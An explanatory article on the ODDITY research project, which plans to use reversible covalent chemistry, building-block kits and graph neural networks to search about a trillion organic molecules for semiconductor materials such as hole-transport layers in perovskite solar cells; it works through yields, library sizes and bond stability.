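# The ODDITY project: using AI and reversible chemistry to search a trillion molecules for new materials

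## The award, the team and the problem they want to solve

ODDITY (On-Demand Discovery by Molecular IngenuiTY) is a six-year research project in materials chemistry. Three research groups in Germany and Britain want to search a very large set of carbon-based molecules by computer, pick out those that should have a desired property, and make them from a stock of ready-made parts. On 12 November 2026 the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funding body for basic research, announced a Synergy Grant for the project. The grant is worth €9.7 million, according to *Material-Baukasten von morgen* (2026), the announcement from Friedrich-Alexander-Universität Erlangen-Nürnberg (FAU), where the project's coordinator holds a chair.

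Zika, Hernandez Ferreiro and colleagues (2026) write in *Advanced materials*, a report from the ERC's executive agency, that affordable clean energy, greenhouse gas capture and less power-hungry computing depend on new materials. They also want these materials to use abundant elements and to be designed with their whole life cycle in mind. Organic materials have an advantage in abundance because they consist mostly of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen, nitrogen and sulphur.

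Finding the right molecule is difficult because chemical space, the set of all molecules that could exist under stated limits such as size and permitted elements, is far too large to explore one molecule at a time. FAU cites estimates of up to 10⁶⁰ possible functional structures. The team wants to raise the number of molecules that researchers can search systematically from about 100 million to a trillion, and to ensure that chemists can make the molecules identified in the search.

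### The grant and the competition for it

An ERC Synergy Grant funds a team of two to four principal investigators to work on a problem that needs their combined skills, whereas the ERC's other main grants go to single researchers. According to EU-Büro's *Synergy Grants*, a guide from a German advice office for applicants to EU research programmes, a project can last up to six years and receive up to €10 million. A team can ask for up to €4 million more in justified cases, for example to buy large equipment, move an investigator to Europe or run a major field study. Each investigator must spend at least 30% of their working time on the project.

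The ERC pays all of a project's eligible direct costs, such as salaries and equipment, plus a flat 25% of that sum for overheads. If the €9.7 million includes the overheads, about €7.8 million is left for research, or €1.3 million a year shared among three groups. That is generous for academic chemistry, but even at one euro per molecule, the whole €9.7 million would pay for fewer than one in 100,000 of a trillion molecules. The project therefore depends on making very few of the molecules and using predictions for the rest.

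FAU does not break down the €9.7 million by partner. An equal division would give each about €3.2 million, but nobody has reported such a split. Universität Heidelberg's *Heidelberger Wissenschaftler erhält hochdotierten ERC Synergy Grant* (2026) does give a share for an antibody project funded in the same round: the university's own investigator receives just under €2.2 million of about €10 million.

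The ERC received 957 Synergy Grant proposals in 2026 and funded 48 (CNRS Mathématiques, *ERC Synergy Grant 2026*, 2026), for a total of €500 million (ERC, 2026). The success rate was 5.0% and the mean grant was about €10.4 million, so ODDITY's award is slightly smaller than average. The mean can exceed the €10 million ceiling because some teams get the extra money. A year earlier, the ERC funded 66 of 712 proposals, a success rate of 9.3%, for a total of €684 million (ERC, 2025). The average grant hardly changed between the two rounds, but applications rose by 34% and the number of grants fell by 27%. These two changes contributed about equally to the drop in the success rate.

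The award, which went to one in twenty proposals, is decent evidence that specialists found this team and this plan persuasive. EU-Büro describes a convincing combination of expertise as crucial to showing that a project is feasible. But reviewers judge a proposal before the work begins, so they could not have known whether the chemistry works across thousands of different parts.

### The three investigators

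Christoph Brabec of Forschungszentrum Jülich, a national research centre in western Germany, coordinates ODDITY. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), which announced the award on the same day in *KI soll neue Materialien nach Maß entwickeln* (2026), is a partner, though some reports present the project as KIT's. Helmholtz's *ERC Synergy Grants* (2026), a list from the association that includes both Jülich and KIT, names Brabec as coordinator and KIT's Pascal Friederich as a participant. Jülich's press release, available as idw's *ERC Synergy Grant für den Material-Baukasten von morgen* (2026), also names Brabec as coordinator. The confusion is easy to understand because a Synergy Grant has no junior partners. Oxford University's *Five ERC Synergy Grants awarded to Oxford researchers for ambitious new collaborations* (2026), for example, says the university's winners will "co-lead"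 their projects.

Brabec works on solar cells, especially those that manufacturers could print or coat from a liquid instead of cutting from silicon. He belongs to the photovoltaics branch of the Institute of Energy Materials and Devices at Jülich and holds the chair for materials in electronics and energy technology at FAU. He focuses on the finished device, where a molecule that looks promising in theory has to work in a thin film between two electrodes.

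Friederich is a computer scientist who works on materials. His research group at KIT, AiMat, applies artificial intelligence to materials simulation, computational materials design and automated experiments, according to *KIT Professor receives Heinz Maier Leibnitz Prize of the DFG*. He won that prize, a leading German award for young scientists, and also the 2025 Manfred Fuchs Prize of the Heidelberg Academy of Sciences and Humanities. The Manfred Fuchs Prize recognized his use of AI to develop new chemical materials, according to KIT's *Award for pioneering research at the intersection of artificial intelligence*. He and Brabec have already searched together for a better solar-cell layer.

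The third investigator, Iain McCulloch of the University of Oxford, is a chemist who designs and makes organic semiconductors, many of them polymers, for transistors and solar cells. Judging by the three investigators' careers, McCulloch's group will probably devise the chemistry, Friederich's will build the predictive models and Brabec's will test the results in devices.

### What an organic semiconductor does

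Most carbon compounds, including ordinary plastics, are electrical insulators. An organic semiconductor is a carbon-based material that carries electric charge and can absorb or emit light. It has these properties because single and double bonds alternate along a chain or around a ring of its carbon atoms, which lets some of the electrons spread out over the whole chain or ring instead of staying between two particular atoms.

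These electrons can have only certain energies. The two most important levels are the highest one that holds electrons, called the HOMO (highest occupied molecular orbital), and the lowest empty one, the LUMO (lowest unoccupied molecular orbital). A photon, or particle of light, can lift an electron across the gap between them if it carries enough energy. The longest wavelength that works, in nanometres, is roughly 1,240 divided by the gap in electronvolts. A molecule with a gap of 2 electronvolts therefore absorbs light at wavelengths of about 620 nanometres, which is orange-red, and shorter. Chemists can adjust both levels by lengthening the chain, swapping one atom for another or attaching a group that pulls electrons away. This is the main attraction of organic semiconductors, which already produce the light in many phone displays.

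An electron that leaves the HOMO creates a gap, called a hole, that behaves like a positive charge. In most organic films, electrons and holes travel by hopping from one molecule to the next, and a hop is likely only if the two molecules' electron clouds overlap. The arrangement of the molecules therefore matters as much as the molecules themselves. FAU gives the example of a molecule that transports charge very well but performs poorly in the thin layer of a solar cell because its neighbours lie at unfavourable angles.

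### The layers of a perovskite solar cell

Organic semiconductors have a supporting but important role in perovskite solar cells, thin-film cells whose light-absorbing layer has the perovskite crystal structure. This layer is usually about half a micrometre thick and made of a compound of lead, a halogen such as iodine, and small positive ions. When it absorbs light, it produces electrons and holes, which must reach opposite electrodes to be useful. If they recombine on the way, their energy is lost.

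The layers on either side of the perovskite separate the electrons from the holes. A typical cell consists, in order, of a transparent electrode on glass, an electron-transport layer, the perovskite, a hole-transport layer and a metal electrode, though some designs swap the two transport layers. The hole-transport material, often an organic semiconductor, carries holes from the perovskite to the electrode and keeps electrons out. Its HOMO must be at the right energy relative to the holes in the perovskite. A HOMO that is too low creates a barrier to the holes, while one that is too high lets them pass easily but lowers the cell's voltage. The material should also conduct well, dissolve in a solvent that doesn't damage the layer beneath, dry to a smooth film and withstand years of heat and light, and a molecule that meets one of these requirements can still fail the others.

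Researchers compare cells by power conversion efficiency, the share of incoming light energy that the cell turns into electricity:

efficiency = (J × V × FF) / P

Here J is the current per unit area when the electrodes are joined directly, V is the voltage when no current flows, and P is the power of the incoming light per unit area. FF, the fill factor, is needed because a cell cannot deliver its full current and full voltage at once. Standard test light supplies 100 milliwatts per square centimetre. A cell with a current of 25 milliamperes per square centimetre, a voltage of 1.15 volts and a fill factor of 0.83 delivers about 23.9 milliwatts per square centimetre, an efficiency of 23.9%. The theoretical limit for a cell with a single absorber is about 33%. A better hole-transport material mostly raises the voltage, by reducing losses where the layers touch, and the fill factor, by lowering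 resistance.

### From small changes to inverse design

Chemists have mostly found such materials by modifying ones that already work. According to FAU, researchers alter the structure of known molecules in small steps and test each version, often many times over, without always knowing beforehand whether they can make the next one.

There are good reasons for this caution. A close relative of a known molecule will probably dissolve, crystallise and conduct in a similar way, and the old recipe will probably still work with one ingredient changed. A new kind of molecule needs a new recipe, and long recipes waste material. If eight steps each give 80% of the possible product, only 17% is left at the end. Small changes also make results easier to interpret. If a chemist lengthens one side chain (a group attached to a molecule's main frame that changes properties such as solubility and packing)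 and the efficiency falls, the side chain is the likely cause. But the search stays close to where it began, so a series of small improvements can end at a molecule that is better than all its near relatives and still much worse than one with a quite different shape.

The ODDITY researchers use inverse design. They first choose the function they want, such as strong light absorption with low-loss charge transport, and then look for molecules that should provide it. The usual, forward approach is to start with a molecule x and determine its property f(x), which a laboratory can measure for one molecule at a time. The inverse approach is to start with a target value y and look for an x for which f(x) is close to y.

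No formula inverts f to give a molecule from its properties. Many molecules may share the same value, and some combinations of properties may belong to no molecule. In practice, researchers replace the slow measurement with a surrogate model, a fast learned approximation, and have a computer search a permitted set of molecules for those whose predicted properties are closest to the target. The results are only as reliable as those predictions. With several targets, researchers must also decide how much of one property they would give up for another.

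The set of molecules a search may consider also matters, and ODDITY's plan is most distinctive here. If a program may propose any structure that obeys the rules of chemical bonding, its best answer may be a molecule that nobody can make, or that takes a skilled chemist a year to make. Brabec's stated aim is to settle at the start whether a molecule can be made. The project would search only molecules that chemists can assemble from a fixed kit, so every answer would come with a way of making it. However, the search will miss the best molecule for a task if it can't be built from the kit. Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on how varied the kit is and how reliably its parts join.

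Under the plan FAU describes, the kit will contain hundreds of side chains and thousands of building blocks, which are ready-made molecular fragments that chemists can join into larger molecules. Chemists will be able to undo and remake the bonds between the blocks. Machine-learning models are meant to use a molecule's structure to predict the properties of the solid it forms, including the effects of packing, so that the team need not test every combination. The predictions will go into digital libraries that users can search by property, which common molecular libraries do not allow. The team must then show that candidates from the libraries work as real materials.

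FAU names several uses: more efficient solar cells, electronics that need less power, drugs that reach their target in the body more precisely, energy storage and quantum materials. The first two are close to what the three investigators already do. The others would need expertise from outside the team, so it is safer to read them as possible uses of the method than as things the grant will deliver. FAU describes cutting the development of a material from years to weeks as a long-term vision, along with creating functional molecules that users can take apart and recycle completely. The team's aim for the project itself is the ten-thousandfold larger search.

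As of early December 2026, the team has published neither its full proposal nor any results. In its account, FAU does not say which reaction will join the building blocks, which material the team will look for first, or how many molecules the team expects to make. It also does not explain what makes a molecule "systematically searchable". This matters because a computer can list a molecule in a library without reliably predicting what the molecule does.

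## How reusable building blocks could yield a trillion molecules

Neither FAU nor Jülich names a source for the figure of 10⁶⁰ possible molecules, but it almost certainly goes back to a 1996 review of computer-aided drug design by Regine Bohacek and two colleagues. Because they were interested in drugs, they considered only small molecules, with up to 30 atoms of carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and sulphur. (Such counts usually leave out hydrogen, which fills any remaining bonds.) They made a rough estimate by multiplying the choices available as a molecule grows atom by atom, with allowances for branches and rings, but did not check whether each structure would be stable.

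Estimates of how many molecules are possible vary widely with the assumptions behind them. *Molpher*, a paper on software for exploring chemical space, cites published estimates for drug-like molecules ranging from 10²³ to 10¹⁰⁰, and mentions some much lower figures. One of these, 3.4 billion, is based on the growth of chemical databases, so it probably reflects chemists' output more than the number of molecules that could exist.

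Lists of individual structures give more reliable counts. Jean-Louis Reymond's group at the University of Bern has used computers to list every molecule up to a given size that passes certain stability tests. According to *Molpher*, the group found 26.4 million molecules with up to 11 atoms and 970 million with up to 13. A separate implementation of the method, in *Virtual fragment screening for DNA repair inhibitors in vast chemical space*, produced a reasonably close count of 21.2 million molecules with up to 11 atoms. The group's longest list, described in *Enumeration of 166 Billion Organic Small Molecules in the Chemical Universe Database*, contains 166.4 billion molecules with up to 17 atoms of carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, sulphur and the halogens. Leaving out strained and highly reactive structures shortened that list by at least ten orders of magnitude.

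A formula that other researchers fitted to Reymond's results estimates the number of molecules M for a given number of atoms N:

log₁₀ M = 0.584 × N × log₁₀ N + 0.356

The formula gives about 10³³ molecules for 36 atoms, which those researchers took as the limit for a drug-like molecule. For 30 atoms, the limit in the 1996 review, it gives about 10²⁶. That is 34 orders of magnitude below the review's estimate of 10⁶⁰, and most of the gap probably comes from different criteria for what counts as a molecule.

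Nobody can list all the possible molecules much larger than Reymond's, so *Representative Random Sampling of Chemical Space* (Monterrubio-Chanca and von Rudorff, 2025) estimates how many there are. The method generates a small random sample of the structures that share a chemical formula, then measures how many edits, such as swapping two bonds, turn one structure into another. The logarithm of the number of structures rises roughly in line with the average number of edits, so a modest sample is enough to estimate the total. The estimate has the right order of magnitude for 73% of the formulas with exact counts. Those exact counts, for molecules of up to about ten atoms including hydrogen, add up to 26 trillion structures that obey the bonding rules, though many would be unstable.

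None of these totals describes ODDITY's field very well. Spiro-OMeTAD, the hole-transport material perovskite researchers have used most, has 93 non-hydrogen atoms, so molecules of its kind fall outside the 1996 estimate. The plan depends on whether its trillion molecules are varied enough to include some very good ones, not on the total number possible. A trillion would be a tiny fraction of that total whether it is 10²⁶ or 10⁶⁰.

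### From 2,200 parts to a trillion combinations

Jülich's release on idw gives the target as "eine Billion" molecules. A German *Billion* is 10¹², or a trillion in English, which matches the ten-thousandfold increase from 100 million given in the release.

A fairly small kit can reach that number. Suppose each molecule consists of three blocks in a row and carries one type of side chain. With 2,000 blocks available for each position and 200 side chains, the number of combinations is

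2,000 × 2,000 × 2,000 × 200 = 1.6 × 10¹²

If the two ends are interchangeable, A–B–C and C–B–A are the same molecule, and the total falls to about 8 × 10¹¹. These numbers are illustrative, but they fit the "thousands" of blocks and "hundreds" of side chains in the plan. A chemist would need to stock 2,200 parts, a large but not unreasonable collection for a university laboratory.

The total depends heavily on the counting rules. Halving both the number of blocks and the number of side chains would cut it to a sixteenth, while letting each of the three blocks carry its own side chain would raise it to 6.4 × 10¹⁶. Because a trillion molecules is easy to reach on paper, the number alone is little indication of how hard the project is.

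Real blocks also have to fit together. Many joining reactions need two different partners, like a plug and a socket. If the end blocks all have plugs and the middle blocks all have two sockets, a kit of 2,000 might split into 1,000 of each. The count then drops to about 10¹¹ molecules, an eighth of the earlier figure. To get back to a trillion, the team would need about 2,150 blocks of each type, which is still in the thousands.

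The side chains could be a bigger practical problem. If chemists can add them in a separate, dependable step, they need to stock only 200 side chains alongside the 2,000 blocks. But if they must build each side chain into a block beforehand, 2,000 blocks with 200 options each become 400,000 different compounds, which is no longer a small kit. Neither FAU nor Jülich explains how the side chains will attach.

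A kit does make it easier to draw a fair sample of molecules. Monterrubio-Chanca and von Rudorff warn that existing databases are biased towards molecules that resemble one another, which can mislead anyone using them to generalise about chemical space as a whole. Sampling all possible molecules fairly takes a method as elaborate as theirs, but sampling a library of combinations only requires picking a random part for each position. The ODDITY team could therefore train and check its models on a sample that represents the whole library, provided that the chemists can make the molecules selected.

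### Drug researchers already search libraries of this size

Chemical suppliers have offered drug companies something similar for years. A make-on-demand library lists molecules that the supplier mostly hasn't made but expects to be able to make from blocks in stock, using reactions it knows well. Customers search the list by computer and order a few. OTAVA's CHEMriya library contains 11 billion such molecules, according to Indian Chemical News' *11 billion novel molecules*. Another supplier, Enamine, has over five trillion in its xREAL Space, according to Bleicher's (2026) *Finding Needles in Trillion-Molecule Haystacks with Evolutionary Design*, a post on the blog of a company that sells software for searching such libraries.

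Five trillion is five times ODDITY's target. A computer can store the parts and the rules for joining them instead of listing every molecule, because they contain the same information. Customers make only a tiny fraction of the molecules. Indian Chemical News describes companies that explore billions of compounds and synthesise only hundreds. The same article mentions early reports of work going twice as fast at a tenth of the cost, but these come from firms with a commercial interest.

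ODDITY would not be the first project to search a trillion molecules that chemists can probably make. Jülich's figure of about 100 million searchable molecules "today" doesn't fit drug research, and the release doesn't say what it refers to. The figure may come from PubChem, a free US government database that lists a little over 100 million known compounds, or it may refer to collections of molecules with calculated electronic properties.

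The kind of molecule and the kind of property would be new. Drug libraries consist mostly of small molecules, and suppliers often join the parts by amide bonds, which largely keep electrons from spreading from one part to the next. In an organic semiconductor, the parts are usually flat rings, and the links between them have to let electrons through. Drug researchers often search by docking, in which a computer tests how well a molecule fits into a pocket in a protein. *Virtual fragment screening for DNA repair inhibitors in vast chemical space* treats docking several billion compounds as feasible now. Docking needs only one molecule and one protein, but a solar-cell layer contains an enormous number of copies of the same molecule, and its performance depends on how they pack.

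Drug companies' experience is still encouraging for ODDITY because it shows that a library can be useful even when almost none of its molecules have been made, as long as suppliers can usually make the few that customers order.

### How a reversible bond forms and comes apart

Reversible chemistry, also called dynamic covalent chemistry, uses bonds that chemists can undo and remake. The textbook example is imine formation, though ODDITY may use a different reaction.

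One block carries an aldehyde group, in which a carbon atom has a double bond to oxygen. The other carries an amine group, a nitrogen atom with two hydrogens. When the two meet, the nitrogen forms a bond to the carbon, and the carbon's double bond to oxygen becomes a single bond. With the help of a little acid, the oxygen then leaves with two hydrogens as a molecule of water, and a double bond forms between the carbon and the nitrogen. This double bond is the imine. With R and R′ standing for the rest of the two blocks, the reaction is

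R–CHO + H₂N–R′ ⇌ R–CH=N–R′ + H₂O

The double arrow means the reaction runs both ways. Water can add to the imine and split it into the original blocks. Another amine can also replace the first one directly, without the imine splitting first. Eventually, bonds break as often as they form and the proportions in the flask stop changing, although individual molecules continue to swap parts. At this equilibrium, the proportions depend on how stable each product is, regardless of which formed first.

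This gives the chemistry a form of error correction. For example, chemists make many covalent organic frameworks, which are porous crystals, by linking flat blocks into a regular net with imine bonds. A block that joins in the wrong place can detach and reattach, and the regular net builds up because it is more stable. If the bonds were permanent from the start, the same blocks would usually form a disordered solid.

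However, error correction favours the most stable mixture, which may not be what the chemist wants. For example, a middle block B with two identical aldehyde groups can bond to amine A or amine C at either end. If the amines are added in equal amounts and all the bonds are equally stable, a quarter of the product is A–B–A, half is A–B–C and a quarter is C–B–C. Even a pure sample of A–B–C will turn into this mixture if conditions still allow the blocks to exchange.

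That could make the library far smaller than a trillion molecules. In the example of 2,000 blocks with interchangeable ends, only about 800 million of the 800 billion molecules have the same block at both ends. If chemists could make only those cleanly, the library would be a thousand times smaller, and only eight times larger than the 100 million molecules from which the project starts. To avoid this, chemists could give the middle block two different reactive groups, each of which joins only its own kind of partner, or make the first bond permanent before forming the second. Either approach would mean more work on every block or more steps for every molecule.

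Chemists don't yet have general rules for predicting which partners will pair up in a complicated mixture. A project called DISC aims to find out what governs selectivity in dynamic covalent systems and to build the data sets and predictive models the field lacks, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of the research it funds. Although DISC focuses on sensors, the same gap in knowledge affects work on semiconductors. ODDITY can avoid much of the difficulty by putting only the intended parts in each flask, but this requires a separate reaction for each molecule.

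Once the right molecule has formed, the exchange has to stop. Removing the acid and water and cooling the product will slow it considerably. To stop it permanently, chemists can convert the imine into another kind of bond. The simplest way is to add hydrogen, which turns the carbon–nitrogen double bond into a single bond, but this also blocks the electrons' path between the blocks and could ruin a semiconductor. Building the carbon and nitrogen into a new aromatic ring is better because it locks them in place and keeps the path open. That takes another reaction, which also has to work for thousands of combinations.

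### How much of the product forms

The balance between the two directions limits the yield. Suppose a flask starts with equal amounts of aldehyde and amine and no water, and a fraction x of each has reacted at equilibrium. There are then x parts of imine, x parts of water, and 1 − x parts each of unreacted aldehyde and amine. The equilibrium constant K is the product of the amounts on the right of the reaction divided by the product of those on the left:

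K = x² / (1 − x)²

Taking the square root and rearranging gives x = √K / (1 + √K). For K = 100, x is 10/11, or 91%. A three-block molecule has two such bonds, so if they form independently, 0.91 × 0.91, or 83%, of the molecules are complete.

| Equilibrium constant K | Yield for one bond | Yield for two bonds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76% | 58% |
| 100 | 91% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 98% |

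At a yield of 83%, which most chemists would consider good, nearly all of the remaining 17% consists of molecules with one end missing. These closely resemble the product but still have a reactive group, and in a semiconductor film such impurities can trap charges. Separating them isn't simple, because silica gel, the usual material for purifying organic compounds, is slightly acidic and can break imines. Crystallising the product is gentler, but not every molecule crystallises well.

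Chemists can shift the equilibrium towards the product by removing water or adding more of a starting material. If they remove water until only 1% as much remains as there was aldehyde at the start, the yield per bond at K = 100 rises from 91% to 99%. Doubling the amount of amine has about the same effect, though they then have to remove the excess. The yield also rises if the product crystallises out of the solution. These techniques are routine, so a middling K is not a serious obstacle for one molecule, but it is harder to use them on thousands of combinations without adjusting the recipe each time.

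At room temperature, K = 100 corresponds to an energy difference of only about 11 kilojoules per mole between the two sides of the reaction. Swapping one block for another can easily change that by several kilojoules per mole. A change of 5.7 kilojoules per mole changes K tenfold, or one row of the table, so a single recipe will give very different yields across a large kit.

### Building with permanent bonds instead

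Most organic semiconductors are made with irreversible reactions. In a Suzuki reaction, for example, one block carries a group containing boron and the other carries a halogen such as bromine. A palladium catalyst removes both groups and directly joins the two carbon atoms that held them. The reaction is so common because these carbon–carbon bonds let electrons through and are extremely durable.

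Martin Burke of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign has spent years turning it into an automated system for assembling molecules from blocks. In the basic version, each block has a halogen at one end and a boron group at the other. A chemical cap keeps the boron group from reacting, so a block can't join to copies of itself. The machine couples the halogen end to the growing molecule, purifies the product, removes the cap and repeats with the next block.

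Burke calls the approach "blocc chemistry" in a 2026 article in *Science*. Adrien (2026) reports in *Des machines pourront assembler des molécules comme des Lego* that more than 300 blocks are available, and that hundreds of laboratories have used them to make drugs, farm chemicals, diagnostic probes and materials. A robot needs only a short list of standard operations, because the same family of reactions makes every link. Adrien adds that this repetition gives AI systems better-structured data, and that researchers have already combined the method with AI to look for organic materials.

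Burke's blocks are a serious alternative to ODDITY's plan. Placing 300 blocks in three positions gives 27 million combinations, or 5.4 billion with 200 side chains. With the same side chains, a kit of 2,000 blocks would give 1.6 trillion, as before. The size of the library depends on the number of combinations, which is the same for permanent and reversible bonds. Burke's method also avoids the scrambling of A–B–C, because the blocks join in a fixed order and stay in place.

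Reversible chemistry must therefore offer other advantages. Imine formation needs no palladium, traces of which can harm a device, and its only by-product is water. Wrongly joined blocks can separate and rejoin correctly instead of ending up as waste. Chemists might also take apart an unsuccessful molecule and reuse its blocks, which would make a costly kit last longer. Jülich's release on idw says the approach will let researchers create molecules in record time, but it gives no figures. To justify the approach, the team would have to show that its chemistry produces more pure molecules per week, or per euro, than a Suzuki machine.

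An earlier paper may hint at which reaction the investigators will choose. In 2018 McCulloch co-authored a paper in *Nature Communications*, with Ada Onwubiko as first author, on semiconducting polymers made by aldol condensation. Like imine formation, this reaction joins two blocks through a double bond and releases water, and it needs no palladium or other transition metal. The double bonds also stop the blocks from twisting relative to one another, which helps electrons spread along the chain. McCulloch's group might naturally build on that experience, but this is an inference from one paper. Aldol condensation is also much harder to reverse than imine formation once the water has left, so it might work better for locking a molecule than as the reversible step.

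### Can chemists make whatever the search finds?

Like ODDITY, the program in *Generative Molecular Design with Steerable and Granular Synthesizability Control* (2025) restricts its search to molecules that chemists should be able to make. Users can require particular building blocks, require or forbid certain reactions, and ask for as few steps as possible. The program gives a predicted way of making each molecule it proposes.

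A predicted route can still fail in the laboratory. A program that draws on hundreds of reactions may have only scattered data on how each behaves with unfamiliar partners. ODDITY's narrower approach could be more dependable, because a team that uses one or two reactions thousands of times will learn where they stop working. Even with a fixed kit, a synthesis can fail because bulky groups get in each other's way or a half-built molecule drops out of solution before the second block has joined.

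Small failure rates add up because each molecule needs several links. Suppose a typical molecule needs two links between blocks and one to a side chain. If each link works in 95% of cases, chemists can make 86% of the library. If each works in 80% of cases, they can make 51%. The project could tolerate even the lower rate, which would still leave about half a trillion molecules. Enamine has reported success rates of around 80% for an earlier make-on-demand library, and drug companies have found that good enough.

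The team could measure its own success rate quite cheaply by trying to make 1,000 molecules drawn at random. The share that succeeded would give the rate for the whole library to within about three percentage points. This measurement would be much more useful than another estimate of how many combinations exist.

The failures may not be evenly spread, though. An amine reacts readily with an aldehyde because its nitrogen has electrons to share. Groups that pull electrons away make it less reactive, and they also lower the HOMO, the energy level that has to match the perovskite in a solar cell. The slowest reactions may cluster among molecules with low HOMOs, so a search for such molecules would run into failures more often than the average suggests. The team will need to know which combinations fail as well as how many, and to use that knowledge in the search.

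### Will the bonds last as long as a solar panel?

The main objection to reversible chemistry is that a bond that breaks easily in a flask may also break in a device. Manufacturers commonly guarantee silicon solar panels for 25 years or more, and perovskite panels will have to compete with them.

By a rough calculation, the bonds must break about three million times more slowly in the panel than in the flask. If a panel can tolerate losing 5% of its bonds in 25 years, and they break at a steady rate, their half-life must be about 340 years. During synthesis, a half-life of about an hour would be convenient, because the blocks could then settle into place within a day.

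Cooling from 120 °C in the flask to 45 °C in the panel provides part of that factor, slowing a reaction with an energy barrier of 100 kilojoules per mole about 1,400 times. The remaining factor of roughly 2,000 would have to come from removing the acid and water and from the rigidity of the solid film. That is plausible for a dry, clean film in a well-sealed panel, but panels in hot places spend many hours above 45 °C, and seals leak. The standard damp-heat test for solar panels lasts 1,000 hours at 85 °C and 85% relative humidity, and hot, damp air can break a simple imine bond.

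Perovskites present a further risk. Many contain methylammonium, a small positive ion that can lose a proton and become methylamine. Since amines can replace one another in an imine, methylamine from the perovskite absorber could in principle cut the molecules in the layer next to it. Finding out whether this happens fast enough to matter would take an experiment.

There is some evidence that imine-linked molecules can work in solar cells. In 2015 Michiel Petrus and colleagues made a hole-transport material by joining its parts with imine bonds, and a perovskite solar cell using it reached an efficiency of about 11%. That is low by today's standards, and it was measured on fresh cells, so it doesn't show whether the material would last 25 years on a roof.

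Locking the bonds after assembly is the most convincing remedy. In 2012, Sharath Kandambeth and colleagues made covalent organic frameworks from blocks that first joined through reversible imine bonds and then rearranged into a form that doesn't revert. The materials survived boiling water and 9-molar hydrochloric acid, which would destroy many ordinary imine frameworks. This is impressive chemical stability, but the tests didn't cover decades of heat and ultraviolet light. The rearrangement also weakens the electrons' path through the material, so it would not suit every semiconductor. Other chemists have kept that path open by closing the imine links in such frameworks into aromatic rings.

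Another option is a bond that exchanges only when a catalyst is present. In alkyne metathesis, a molybdenum or tungsten catalyst lets molecules with carbon–carbon triple bonds swap their halves. Electrons can spread across these bonds, which are about as permanent as any others between carbon atoms once the catalyst is gone. However, many of these catalysts are sensitive to air and moisture, and chemists must remove the metal afterwards as thoroughly as they remove palladium after a Suzuki reaction.

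The choice of bond also affects recycling. FAU's long-term vision includes functional molecules that users can take apart completely, which a bond locked into an aromatic ring prevents. A plain imine would be easy to recycle but might not last. A triple bond that needs a catalyst could be both recyclable and durable, but the chemistry is more difficult. If the team wants durable devices soon, locking the bonds looks safer, though blocks would then be reusable only while a molecule is still being tested.

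## Predicting how a solid behaves from the structure of its molecules

A library of molecules that chemists can make is useful only if the team can tell which ones to make. The models that Jülich describes in its release on idw have to predict the properties of a solid. This is harder than predicting the properties of a single molecule, which is what most machine-learning models in chemistry do.

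The energy levels of a single molecule depend only on its atoms and their arrangement, but the properties of a solid also depend on how its molecules pack together. The same molecule can often form several different crystals, called polymorphs, each with its own properties. *Open Molecular Crystals 2025 (OMC25) Dataset and Models* (Gharakhanyan, Barroso-Luque and colleagues, 2025) puts the energy difference between polymorphs at only a few kilojoules per mole, so predicting which one will form takes very accurate calculations.

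Many useful films aren't crystals. The hole-transport material spiro-OMeTAD, for example, forms a glass in which every molecule has slightly different surroundings. *From absorption spectra to charge transfer in PEDOT nanoaggregates with machine learning* (2019) describes disorder in organic materials on several scales, from the shapes of single molecules and the positions of their nearest neighbours to domains and nanocrystals containing many molecules.

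The solvent, temperature and drying speed used to make the film can also change how its molecules pack. Researchers usually add a lithium salt, which isn't part of the molecule's structure, to raise spiro-OMeTAD's conductivity by orders of magnitude. Energy levels can also shift where the film touches the perovskite, and molecules at the surface may lie at different angles from those in the middle.

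A solid's property is a function f(x, p) of both the molecule x and the processing p. ODDITY could make every film the same way, which would keep p constant and the data consistent. But a very good molecule that needs a different solvent would then look like a poor one.

### Inside a graph neural network

Jülich doesn't specify the type of model, but graph neural networks are the most likely choice because Friederich's group has worked on them for years. These models represent a molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. *Graph neural networks for materials science and chemistry* (Reiser, Neubert and colleagues, 2022), a review from the group, describes the general scheme.

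The input is a list of numbers for each atom and each bond. An atom's list might give its element, its charge, how many bonds it has and whether it belongs to an aromatic ring. A bond's list might record whether it is single or double and whether it is part of the alternating pattern that lets electrons spread out. To predict electronic properties, researchers often add the distances and angles between atoms, because these properties depend on the molecule's exact shape.

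Next comes message passing, in which each atom's list changes according to those of its neighbours. If h_v is the list for atom v, and e_vw describes its bond to a neighbour w, one round consists of two steps:

m_v = Σ M(h_v, h_w, e_vw), summed over all neighbours w

new h_v = U(h_v, m_v)

M is a small neural network that computes a message from each neighbour, and U is another that combines the total with the atom's old list. Training sets the adjustable numbers in both.

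A toy version can use acetaldehyde, CH₃–CH=O, which has two carbon atoms and an oxygen if the hydrogens are left out. Each atom starts with a single number, its electronegativity, which measures how strongly it attracts electrons: 2.55 for carbon and 3.44 for oxygen. Each message is the neighbour's number minus the atom's own, and the update adds a quarter of the messages' total to the atom's number. After one round, the middle carbon has risen to 2.77 because of the oxygen next to it, but the end carbon is still at 2.55. After the second round, the end carbon rises to 2.61 because the oxygen's influence has now travelled two bonds.

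In a real network, each atom has perhaps 128 numbers instead of one. More rounds carry information further, but Reiser and colleagues warn that too many can make neighbouring atoms' lists almost identical, and that information from distant atoms can get distorted. This is a concern for organic semiconductors, whose electrons may spread over a dozen bonds or more. Some newer models avoid the problem by letting atoms that aren't bonded to each other exchange information directly.

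The network then pools the atoms' lists into a single list for the whole molecule, usually by summing or averaging them, so the order of the atoms makes no difference. A sum suits a property that grows with the size of the molecule, such as total energy, and an average suits one that doesn't. A final small network turns the pooled list into the output, such as a predicted HOMO energy.

The network's adjustable numbers start out random, so its first predictions are useless. During training, a computer compares the predictions with known answers and repeatedly changes those numbers slightly to reduce the average squared error. Nobody has to specify which features of a molecule matter, but the network needs many examples to learn them.

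### Learning from quantum calculations

Most of the examples come from density functional theory (DFT), a standard approximate quantum-mechanical method for computing the properties of molecules and solids. DFT works from the overall electron density, which is far simpler than tracking how each electron interacts with all the others. Nobody knows the exact formula that links the density to the energy, so researchers choose among approximations, called functionals.

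A DFT calculation on one molecule can take from minutes to many hours. At an hour each, a trillion molecules would need more than 100 million years of processor time. A trained network predicts the result in a fraction of a second, which makes it a useful surrogate model for DFT.

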